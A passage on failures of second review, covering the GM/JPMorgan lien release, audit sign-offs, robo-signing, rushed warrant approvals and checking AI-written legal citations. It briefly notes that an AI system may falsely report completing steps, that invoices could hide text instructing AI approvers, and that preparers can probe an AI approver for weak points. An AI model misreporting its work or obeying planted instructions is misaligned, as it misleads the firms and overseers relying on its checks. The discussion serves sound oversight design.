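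The third failure involved lawyers on both sides of a deal. In 2008 General Motors was repaying about $300 million of financing that JPMorgan had arranged. The lenders held a security interest, a claim on some of GM's property if it did not pay, and GM's law firm, Mayer Brown, had to prepare the forms to release it. According to the federal appeals court in New York in *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), an associate asked a paralegal who did not know the deal to search for the lenders' registered claims. The search found three, and the associate listed all three for release, although one of them secured a separate loan of about $1.5 billion.

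Mayer Brown sent the list and the draft forms to GM, to JPMorgan and to JPMorgan's own law firm, Simpson Thacher, and nobody noticed the mistake. The forms identified each claim by its registration number, and JPMorgan was the registered lender for all three, so nothing about the third form looked wrong. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to look up the number and read the original registration. The court held that the release was valid because JPMorgan had authorised the filing, even though it never meant to give up its security for the larger loan.

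JPMorgan and its lawyers had a strong incentive to protect that security, unlike the second official in Schikora's game, who shared the bribe. That incentive did not help because the bank and its lawyers checked the paperwork Mayer Brown had prepared. A useful second check would have started from JPMorgan's own records of which registrations belonged to which loan.

### An AI system as the second reader

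An AI system can be the first reader or the second. The nearest experiment on a person checking after a machine is Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch's *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). Participants looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were perfect until the last quarter of the task, when they left out five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working with the robot found 3.3.

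The two groups spent about the same time on each picture and examined about the same area of it. People in the robot group apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. A bank or law firm therefore cannot rely on time logs to show that reviewers are still paying attention. The marks were scripted and the robot inspected nothing, so the study is about trust in a machine with a good record and does not measure any real system's accuracy.

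Having the AI system review second avoids this problem if it reads work just as thoroughly when someone has already checked it. But it may report fewer problems if its instructions mention that a senior partner has approved the draft. A firm can test this by submitting the same flawed draft with and without mention of the approval.

Independence is a bigger concern when one AI system checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from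 different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to loan files or legal briefs. Still, greater accuracy alone does not solve the problem for newer models, since the more accurate models tested made more similar errors.

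More recently, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). A firm should therefore hesitate before accepting an AI system's choice between the system's own draft and an associate's.

These findings mean that a firm has to test an AI reviewer on errors made by the system whose work it will check. In an invented example, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in associates' drafts but only 20% of those in drafts by a similar AI system, because it accepts the same wrong arguments. If a person who catches 60% of the errors in both kinds of draft also reviews them, the two together miss 16% of the associates' errors and 32% of the AI system's, assuming their misses are independent. The firm can also compare the errors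 that two reviewers find to estimate how many both missed, but shared blind spots make that estimate too low.

Using a model from a different company is a reasonable precaution, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps somewhat. Giving the reviewer different evidence probably helps more. In the Revlon case, a second AI system that read the same screen and misunderstood the three fields in the same way would have approved the payment. A reviewer given the intended amount and the total about to leave the bank would only have had to compare two numbers, which ordinary software can do. Similarly, a reviewer with access to a legal database can look up a citation that the drafting system wrote from memory.

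The four-eyes rule protects against fraud only if two people control the two approvals. A bank that lets one employee write the instructions for both the AI maker and the AI checker has given that employee control of both. It needs to separate the logins and the right to change instructions, as it would for human staff. A supplier could also hide text in an invoice instructing AI systems to approve it, and the same text may fool both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. One DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic lines because they ran through the same damaged part of the fuselage.

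An AI approver also gives preparers a new way to learn what gets through. The Swiss loan officers seem to have learned from experience that credit officers left the seven questions alone. A loan officer who can submit a file to an AI approver 20 times in an afternoon, changing one answer each time, could learn its weak points much faster. The bank should keep every rejected version and show them all to whoever reviews the final one.

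## Signing off, and signatures given without review

A bank's checker approves a payment on the bank's behalf. When lawyers and auditors sign, they also make a promise to outsiders, who cannot see the work and have to rely on the signature.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the federal civil rules requires a lawyer to sign every complaint, motion and brief filed in an American federal court. By filing the signed paper, the lawyer certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support, or probably will after further investigation, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who investigated properly has therefore complied even if the client lied convincingly, while one who filed on a hunch may have violated the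 rule even if the hunch turns out to be right.

An audit opinion is similar. The auditor states that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects, and may do so only with sufficient appropriate evidence. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. Both signatures are therefore partly statements that the signer has done the required work. Signing without doing that work makes the signature false even if the document is correct, while a signer who did the work can honestly sign a document that turns out to be wrong.

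Before an American audit firm releases its report, an engagement quality reviewer must also approve it. The reviewer discusses the team's most important judgements with the engagement partner, reads the supporting documents and evaluates the conclusions. Reviewers cannot approve the report if they know of a significant deficiency in the audit. This gives a veto to someone who neither made the judgements nor runs the client relationship. The review adds much less basic checking, because the reviewer reads selected parts of the same file. If a junior auditor has signed for a test that nobody carried out, the reviewer will probably not notice.

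### Whether a named signer does better work

Some regulators have hoped that audit partners would take more care if they had to sign in their own names. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they usually look for signs in the clients' accounts. A common sign is abnormal accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and timing and that a statistical model can't explain. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor let them.

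The most favourable evidence comes from the United Kingdom. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that after partners had to sign personally, abnormal accruals fell and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose. The results generally still pointed to better audits when British companies were compared with American and other European ones. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts also had better information about British companies after the change, partly because of better audits.

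The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures when it introduced a similar rule. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British audits from a time when the UK had no such rule. It found no substantial change on several measures, and its tests seemed sensitive enough to detect an economically significant effect.

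The United States settled for a weaker rule. The PCAOB first suggested in 2009 that partners sign personally, but audit firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits and push them into unnecessary work. Since January 2017, firms have instead had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

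*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year that partners were named. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Cunningham, Li (a co-author of the favourable British study) and colleagues, found similar changes at first. The study then added two comparison groups: companies that already named their partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Against these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant effect. The ninth suggested that companies reported bad news sooner. Early research cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) also found no significant market reaction to the forms.

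Being named may have made American audit partners more cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) reports that auditors issued more going-concern warnings, which tell investors that a company may not survive the coming year, but that more of these warnings were false alarms. A partner who expects to be blamed for missing a bankruptcy has a reason to warn more often, even if they are no better at spotting which companies will fail.

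The difference between the rules explains some of the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that American partners don't personally sign the report, and that American auditors already faced more lawsuits and closer inspection than auditors elsewhere. These differences don't explain the Dutch result, since Blay and colleagues describe the Dutch and British legal and accounting environments as similar.

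The choice of comparison group probably matters more. The British rule applied to financial years beginning from April 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, when profits and auditors' caution were changing for other reasons. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with companies in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. It found that abnormal (or "discretionary") accruals rose in the UK after the change, the opposite of what Carcello and Li found. Because the result reverses with a different comparison group, it is weak support for a large benefit.

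A personal signature may therefore help a little, and naming a partner on a form probably helps less. British fees may have risen because partners did more work before signing, or only because they charged more for the personal risk. None of these studies measured how many errors the signing partner catches.

### What inspectors find after everyone has signed

The PCAOB's inspections come closer to measuring what internal review misses. Inspectors re-examine finished audits that the manager, the engagement partner and the engagement quality reviewer have approved. Part I.A of their report on each firm lists the most serious failures, which are audits where they believe the firm issued its opinion without sufficient evidence.

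The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four combined** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
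| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deficiency rates from PCAOB inspections don't estimate how many of a firm's audits are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors picked 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four. Choosing risky audits pushes the deficiency rate up, but inspectors read only parts of each audit, so they can miss deficiencies elsewhere in the file.

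All three deficient Deloitte audits were among the 48 that inspectors chose because of their risk. They had no serious findings in the 12 they chose at random, but by the formula auditors use for their own samples, a clean result on 12 items is compatible with a deficiency rate as high as 22%.

A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. In one of the three audits, Deloitte did not test any controls over the prices a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue, and it used too small a sample to test revenue in one business unit. The revenue figure may still have been correct. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its books. They did not classify any of the three opinions as incorrect.

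These rates cover failures that remained after review. Nobody publishes how many problems managers and partners fixed before the firm signed, so the rates also don't show what share of problems internal review catches. A firm could lower its rate by doing better work in the first place or by reviewing it better.

The firms credit their own efforts. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, and Deloitte cited a "human-led, AI-powered approach". In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that this fully explains the results and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient.

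Kramer starts with the size of the drop. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been 14% to 17%, and Kramer puts the odds of so large a fall from 2024 by chance at 1 in 14,000. (The AI model Claude did the calculation, and Kramer checked it.) Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB had published a study of the previous year's improvement but had not explained this much larger one.

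The dates on the reports also look odd to Kramer. In 2025 all four had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ranged from May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG to July 22 for EY. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and Kramer thinks the board may have removed some findings at their request. Kramer admits this is "piling one speculation on top of another", because the process is confidential.

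The statistics rule out less than they seem to. The 1-in-14,000 figure is calculated as if both years' audits were random draws from the same pool, but the PCAOB selects most of them by risk and warns that the mix changes from year to year. The dates are weak evidence too. Deloitte's report was among the first that the board approved, and its rate was as low as EY's. Deloitte also had a rate of 4% in 2020, long before the current board.

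The fall from 26% to 20% came before the new board took over, so at least some of the improvement is hard to attribute to it. The further fall to 8% could reflect better audits, softer inspections or both. Restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts, would be a useful cross-check over the next few years because they don't depend only on what inspectors choose to report.

### Signing for work that nobody did

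Auditors sometimes sign for a step in the audit plan without completing it. They call this premature sign-off. In a survey that John Grant Rhode conducted for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities in the 1970s, more than half of the auditors who replied admitted to having done it. The survey is old, and it shows how many people had ever done it, not how many steps they skipped. A supervisor can hardly detect the error by reading, because a false tick looks the same as a true one, so the supervisor has to ask for the invoice or repeat the test.

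American mortgage companies did something similar on a very large scale, a practice that became known as robo-signing after it came to light in 2010. To foreclose on a home in many states, the lender needed a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month without that knowledge. Even with no other duties, this would leave about a minute for each. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, but the statements were still false because the signers swore to knowledge they did not have.

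The best-documented case of a lawyer signing this way comes from a federal judge's opinion, *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014). Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Bock on behalf of Midland Funding over a credit-card debt of about $8,000 that Midland had bought. Bock settled for $3,000. He also sued Pressler, arguing that its complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had meaningfully reviewed the case.

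Pressler's staff and computers had checked the claim several times. Midland sent the data electronically, and a department without lawyers made sure nothing was missing. Software then looked for signs that the debtor was dead or bankrupt, or had already paid. Other employees checked the address, the time limit for suing and the client's instructions, and generated the complaint from a form. The complaint then went to the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. The lawyer saw the draft on one screen and a summary of the data on another, and typed "GD", for "good", to sign and send it.

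Computer records showed that the lawyer had Bock's file open for four seconds. That day the lawyer reviewed 673 complaints and rejected ten. McNulty did not object to automation but ruled against the firm: "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it." When the firm appealed, two federal agencies supported Bock, arguing that a firm that files a complaint is telling the debtor that a lawyer has reviewed the allegations and is reasonably knowledgeable about them (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*, 2015). A court later held that the lack of review was a real enough injury for Bock to sue, as Mondaq's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* reports.

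Reviewing the same two screens for longer would not have helped much. Nobody at Pressler had read Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred the debt to Midland. The checks could catch a bankrupt debtor or a missing address, but hardly any could show whether Midland owned the debt or whether the amount was right. Like the three reviewers of Citibank's Revlon payment, everyone at Pressler relied on the same information. A lawyer's review was the firm's last chance to ask for the underlying documents.

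### Few rejections: good work or no review?

Pressler's lawyer rejected only 1.5% of that day's complaints. On its own, that figure doesn't show whether the review was poor, because earlier checks had already removed many bad claims. The same problem arises with any low rejection rate. If a reviewer never rejects sound work, then:

rejection rate = share of faulty work × detection rate

Each row of this invented example describes 1,000 applications, of which the reviewer rejects 20.

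| Faulty applications | Detection rate | Rejected | Faulty but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 400 | 5% | 20 | 380 |

A supervisor who sees only the rejections cannot tell these three reviewers apart.

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, faced this problem in the largest study of how judges review search warrants. A police officer who wants a warrant submits a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens an application and when the judge decides. The researchers obtained these times for 33,465 applications made between March 2017 and January 2020.

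Judges took a median of 3 minutes 3 seconds to review a warrant application. Approvals took 2 minutes 50 seconds and denials 6 minutes 54 seconds, and a tenth of the approvals took less than a minute. Judges approved 93% of applications on the first attempt and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. The 93% is the better measure of the review, because if an officer adds missing evidence after a denial and then gets the warrant, the judge's check has worked.

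The state's judges dispute the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said that the data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend about 12 minutes on a review on average. But the two sides may be closer than they seem. A few very long reviews can raise the average without changing the median, so reviews could average 12 minutes even if half took three minutes or less. In the study's own data, the average was about nine minutes even after the researchers removed the most extreme cases.

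Three minutes can be enough to review a short, routine application, and Los Angeles court attorneys spend only about four minutes a case on default judgments, so de Figueiredo and colleagues compared review time with document length. The correlation was close to zero (0.07), although longer documents took somewhat longer once the researchers controlled for other factors. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading all of it in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute, compared with about 240 for an average adult. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. Leaving out standard wording and routine drink-driving cases made little difference to the results.

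The researchers also compared judges with each other. In some districts, one judge approved nearly everything while a colleague approved less than 80%. If the applications they received were similar, at least one judge was getting many decisions wrong. But the applications may not have been similar, since police officers said they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty.

For the most direct test, the researchers read 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved. They expected most to be justified, and found several with very thin support. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without specifying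 whose.

The judges denied 6% of first applications, so they were not approving everything unread, but the iPhone warrant shows that obvious mistakes got through. The evidence does not show what share of faulty applications the judges caught, because the researchers had no reliable way to classify all the applications as sound or faulty, and Utah had not kept the text of the denied ones.

Review times are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. Nobody can read 2,700 words in 46 seconds, but a reviewer can keep a file open for ten minutes and still miss its faults, as people did with the pictures in Cymek's robot experiment.

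### Signing for an AI system's work

A signature on AI output still tells a court or a client whom to hold responsible. It may also motivate the signer to check more carefully, though the partner studies suggest that this effect is small. Its main limitation is time. If a signer has enough time only for some of the work, and glances at the rest, then roughly:

overall detection rate = share properly reviewed × detection rate in that share

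Suppose an AI system drafts 300 demand letters a day for a law firm, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. A lawyer with three hours can check 18 letters, or 6% of them. If the lawyer finds 60% of the errors in those letters, they catch 3.6% of all errors. The threat of a heavier penalty might persuade the lawyer to work longer or concentrate harder, but even a perfect reviewer would catch only 6% of the errors in three hours.

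Human preparers can also produce more work than a signer can review, as Pressler's staff did with the help of software. According to Whitehouse (2016), researchers found that clients of auditors with heavy workloads had higher abnormal accruals and were more likely to restate their earnings. But with AI, a firm can increase output a hundredfold without hiring anyone, so no natural limit keeps the amount of work in proportion to the number of people who can sign for it.

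If the lawyer checked 18 letters at random and found no errors, the lawyer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 15% of the whole batch contained errors. That might justify sending reminders, but it would be a poor basis for certifying 300 court complaints, because each complaint needs its own reasonable inquiry. Software could check names and amounts in every complaint against the client's records, but Pressler did much the same and still lost.

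A signature can improve the work if it gives the signer a reason to refuse. A lawyer who faces sanctions may tell the firm to file 18 complaints a day instead of 300, or to hire more reviewers. The lawyer needs the authority to slow things down, which the firm may not want to give. Pressler, for example, described its standardised system as the "secret sauce" that gave it an advantage over competitors.

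When an AI system does the work, the signer also loses the signatures of the people who would have done it. In an audit, a named person signs for each test and can lose their job for lying. An AI system may report that it compared every invoice with the ledger when it did not. Since even auditors have often signed for work they skipped, the signer should not treat an AI system's list of completed steps as evidence. It is better to check records the system did not write, such as a database's log of the system's searches, and to repeat a few of the steps.

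The lawyers who filed AI-written briefs citing invented cases had signed them under Rule 11, as they would any other brief. The risk of sanctions did not make them look up the cases, although court records cannot show how many other lawyers it prompted to check.

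## Checking the citations and the gaps in an AI draft

Lawyers normally proofread for things that seem wrong, so they can miss an invented citation, which usually seems right. The appellate lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich describes a near miss in *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (2026). A brief cited the same case three times. Ehrlich had checked the first two mentions, which were accurate, but read past the third, where the AI tool had put its own summary of the ruling in quotation marks. Because the summary was correct, only comparing the quotation with the court's opinion could show that the judges never wrote those words.

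A lawyer who copies a quotation from an opinion has seen the source. Perhaps nobody has seen the sources cited in an AI draft, so someone has to check every citation against its source.

### Six checks on each citation

An American case citation contains several facts, each of which can be wrong on its own. "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" means that the opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the second series of the Federal Reporter, a published set of court opinions. The rest of the citation means that the passage supporting the writer's point is on page 767, and that the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

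The easiest thing to check is whether the cited authority exists. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, gives the example of a citation to article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. A lawyer can look up a statute in the official code, and a case in a commercial database such as Westlaw or Lexis. Failing to find an authority in a less complete database proves little. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a database built from court decisions. In the same answers, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented when checked against the smaller version, but only 0.1% to 1.1% when checked against the larger one.

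Finding a case in a legal database can also mislead, because the case may still be fake. After a New York judge attached an AI-invented decision to a real opinion in 2023, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly carried the fake decision's text, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Next, the name and the reference have to belong to the same case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the reference is actually that of Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. The lawyer should search by the reference and read the name that comes up. A link that opens a real case is not enough, because UNC Law Library reports that both databases have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same reference.

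A database lookup can settle these two questions, but the others require the text of the source, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains. To check the cited page, the lawyer needs a copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack. In a test from Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), one altered citation for a rule about misleading statements to investors pointed to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. The correct page was seven pages earlier in the same opinion.

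The lawyer can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the exact words. In one of their planted errors, Liu and colleagues changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which kept the meaning but made the quotation false. Westlaw's QuickCheck tool compares quotations automatically, though Ehrlich warns that it examines only words inside quotation marks.

Deciding whether a source supports the point takes more judgement. *LexAgentHallu* gives an example where a real article about a married couple's joint property is cited as the rule on their joint debts. With a case, the lawyer has to read enough of the opinion to see whether the court adopted a statement or was only describing one side's argument. The source's status matters too. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent and a controlling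 statute cannot support the same kind of claim. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

Finally, the authority has to be good law. Lawyers check cases with a citator such as Westlaw's KeyCite, which shows how later courts have treated a decision. For statutes, they need the version that applied on the relevant date, which may not be the current one. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai case in which a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. The court refused in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, so an AI system that reads today's text gets the case wrong. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions examined in the paper cite law that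 has since changed.

AI systems also make the opposite mistake: they apply old rules after an amendment. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law, where Parliament had changed the rules on forcing a party to perform a contract. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) gave confident wrong answers to 6.7% of the problems, Perplexity to 15.0% and Meta AI to 31.7%.

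### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT makes the two simplest errors, which are citing a case that does not exist and attaching the wrong name to a real reference. They wrote 92 drafting prompts based on court filings that had contained invented citations and gave them to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit.

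About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were bad. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Ordinary drafting might produce lower rates, since the prompts came from filings where AI had already made errors, but the count leaves out false quotations and real cases that do not support the point.

Even a low rate per citation adds up over a whole brief:

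chance of at least one bad citation = 1 − (1 − error rate)^number of citations

If errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has a 93% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-5.1's error rate, and a 39% chance at GPT-4o's. Errors are probably not independent, because a model that is weak in one area of law may generate several fake cases in it. At GPT-5.1's rate, a 40-citation brief has 2.6 bad citations on average, so if every affected brief had eight, only about a third of briefs would have any.

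Checking has to be very thorough to make a brief safe. If citations are bad as often as GPT-5.1's and a lawyer catches 90% of the bad ones, 23% of 40-citation briefs will still contain at least one bad citation, again assuming that errors are independent.

In the one large test of them, the best models of late 2026 almost never invented a statute. *NitiBench+* tested 33 models on Thai law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 made 6,157 citations, none of them to a non-existent section. Claude Fable 5.2 cited one non-existent section in 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon cited one in 3,692. Weaker models still invented 11% or more of their citations.

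Those results may not carry over to case law. Statutes number their sections in order, so a wrong guess often matches a real section, while a case citation needs the right names, volume and page. In Phala's *LegalCiteBench* (May 2026), a test based on 1,000 American court opinions, even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling the right citation without a search tool. A model that cannot recall a case can say so instead of inventing one, but it should not cite from memory.

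As models invent fewer citations, checking only that the cited source exists catches a smaller share of the errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. It found that 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, while 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. A lawyer who checked only that each law existed would have caught about 3% of the bad citations. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time.

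According to Ehrlich, legal research tools that retrieve documents from a database are less likely to invent cases, but they can still misdescribe or misquote the real ones they find.

### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a court had decided, 258 of them wrong. AI systems then looked for the errors in a test set of 390 items. The systems could search CourtListener and the web, and could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

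GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) = about 41%

This matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. For every 100 passages that GPT-5 flagged, about 59 were false alarms.

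They also tested a newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 4.8 model, which had a precision of 76.1%, a recall of 62.8% and an F1 of 68.8%. Its F1 was higher than GPT-5's, but it missed 37% of the errors, while GPT-5 missed 16%. F1 gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight. A lawyer who has to answer for the brief would probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors.

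The table shows each system's recall for the five types of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Inexact quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Source does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The results for page numbers are poor partly because about a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could therefore settle questions that GPT-5 could not.

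The 100% score for non-existent cases is probably too high. The researchers made up those citations using reporters that do not exist, whereas a model is more likely to invent a case in a real reporter, which is harder to distinguish from a genuine case missing from the database. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of them. But GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had missed, such as misspelled case names.

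Verma gave the models the text of the cited page, which removed the access problem. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

Their explanations made this worse. In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, the explanation used a phrase like "expressly states" or "explicitly says" about something that was not on the page, which would reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation. Most of these test citations included a quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught those errors, so a firm should run one before using an AI system to check the citations.

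Telling the models to check the page itself improved recall but caused more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-5's recall for wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of valid citations it flagged rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. At the higher rates, in a document with 100 citations, five of which give the wrong page, GPT-5 would flag about three of the five errors and 16 of the 95 valid citations. The lawyer would have to look up 19 citations to find three errors and would still miss the other two.

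A second model can help, but it can also make mistakes. Demir gave models passages from court opinions with a cited case's ruling blanked out, and asked them to choose the ruling from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the list didn't include the right ruling, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those passages.

Demir then accepted an answer from the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if a cheaper model, trained to give probabilities, agreed with it. Wrong choices fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages. But the share sent to a person even though the right ruling was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The six models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better at stronger settings.

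### Finding what the draft leaves out

These checkers examine only the authorities a draft cites, so they miss any it should have cited but didn't. Williams thinks the lawyer has to redo the research to find those.

But omissions sometimes leave traces in the draft. When Demir's models did not have the right ruling, they usually chose a similar one, so a citation that doesn't quite fit its sentence may mark a place where a better authority is missing. A lawyer who reads the cited opinions to check that they support the draft may also come across the missing case, since judges often discuss decisions that go the other way. Neither check helps if the draft omits an entire issue.

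A lawyer can also find some omissions without repeating all the research. They can list the authorities they expect before reading the draft, then search from the legal question instead of the draft's answer. Ehrlich warns that if a lawyer asks an AI tool for a case that "stands for proposition X", the tool supplies one and the lawyer stops researching, so they never see contrary authority. The lawyer should run a second search for the strongest authorities against the client. Ehrlich also recommends a fresh session, because a model that helped write an argument tends to defend it.

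Two searches also give a rough estimate of what both missed:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search / found by both

Suppose the first search finds 20 relevant authorities, the second finds 15, and 12 are in both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The searches found 23 between them, so about two are still missing. As with two reviewers, the estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same authorities, which may happen if they use the same keywords or the same AI model.

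Reviewers can also measure omissions when someone else has already done the research. *NitiBench+* compared the statute sections that models cited with those the court had relied on. Even with a search tool, the best models found only 69% to 88% of the court's sections. A court's list is an imperfect answer key, and a lawyer in a live case has no such list. But a firm could run its tool on similar decided cases to learn how often it misses something important.

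Opposing counsel provide another check, since they do their own research and have a reason to look for contrary authority. But they see the brief only after it is filed, when an omission may already have damaged the lawyer's credibility, and they don't always look closely. Verma notes that in one California appeal, opposing counsel did not alert the court even to invented citations, which are much easier to find than omissions.

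### Whether checking uses up the time saved

The time spent checking may cancel out the benefit of using AI. Yuvaraj calls this the "verification-value paradox". In Williams's summary, AI's efficiency gives lawyers more reason to check its output by hand, which often leaves little net value. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations.

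Verifying a draft is often quicker than writing one. A lawyer may have to skim 20 opinions to find a case that supports a point, but only has to read the relevant part of one opinion to confirm that a suggested case supports it. A careful lawyer would have read the cited cases anyway, so much of the checking isn't extra work.

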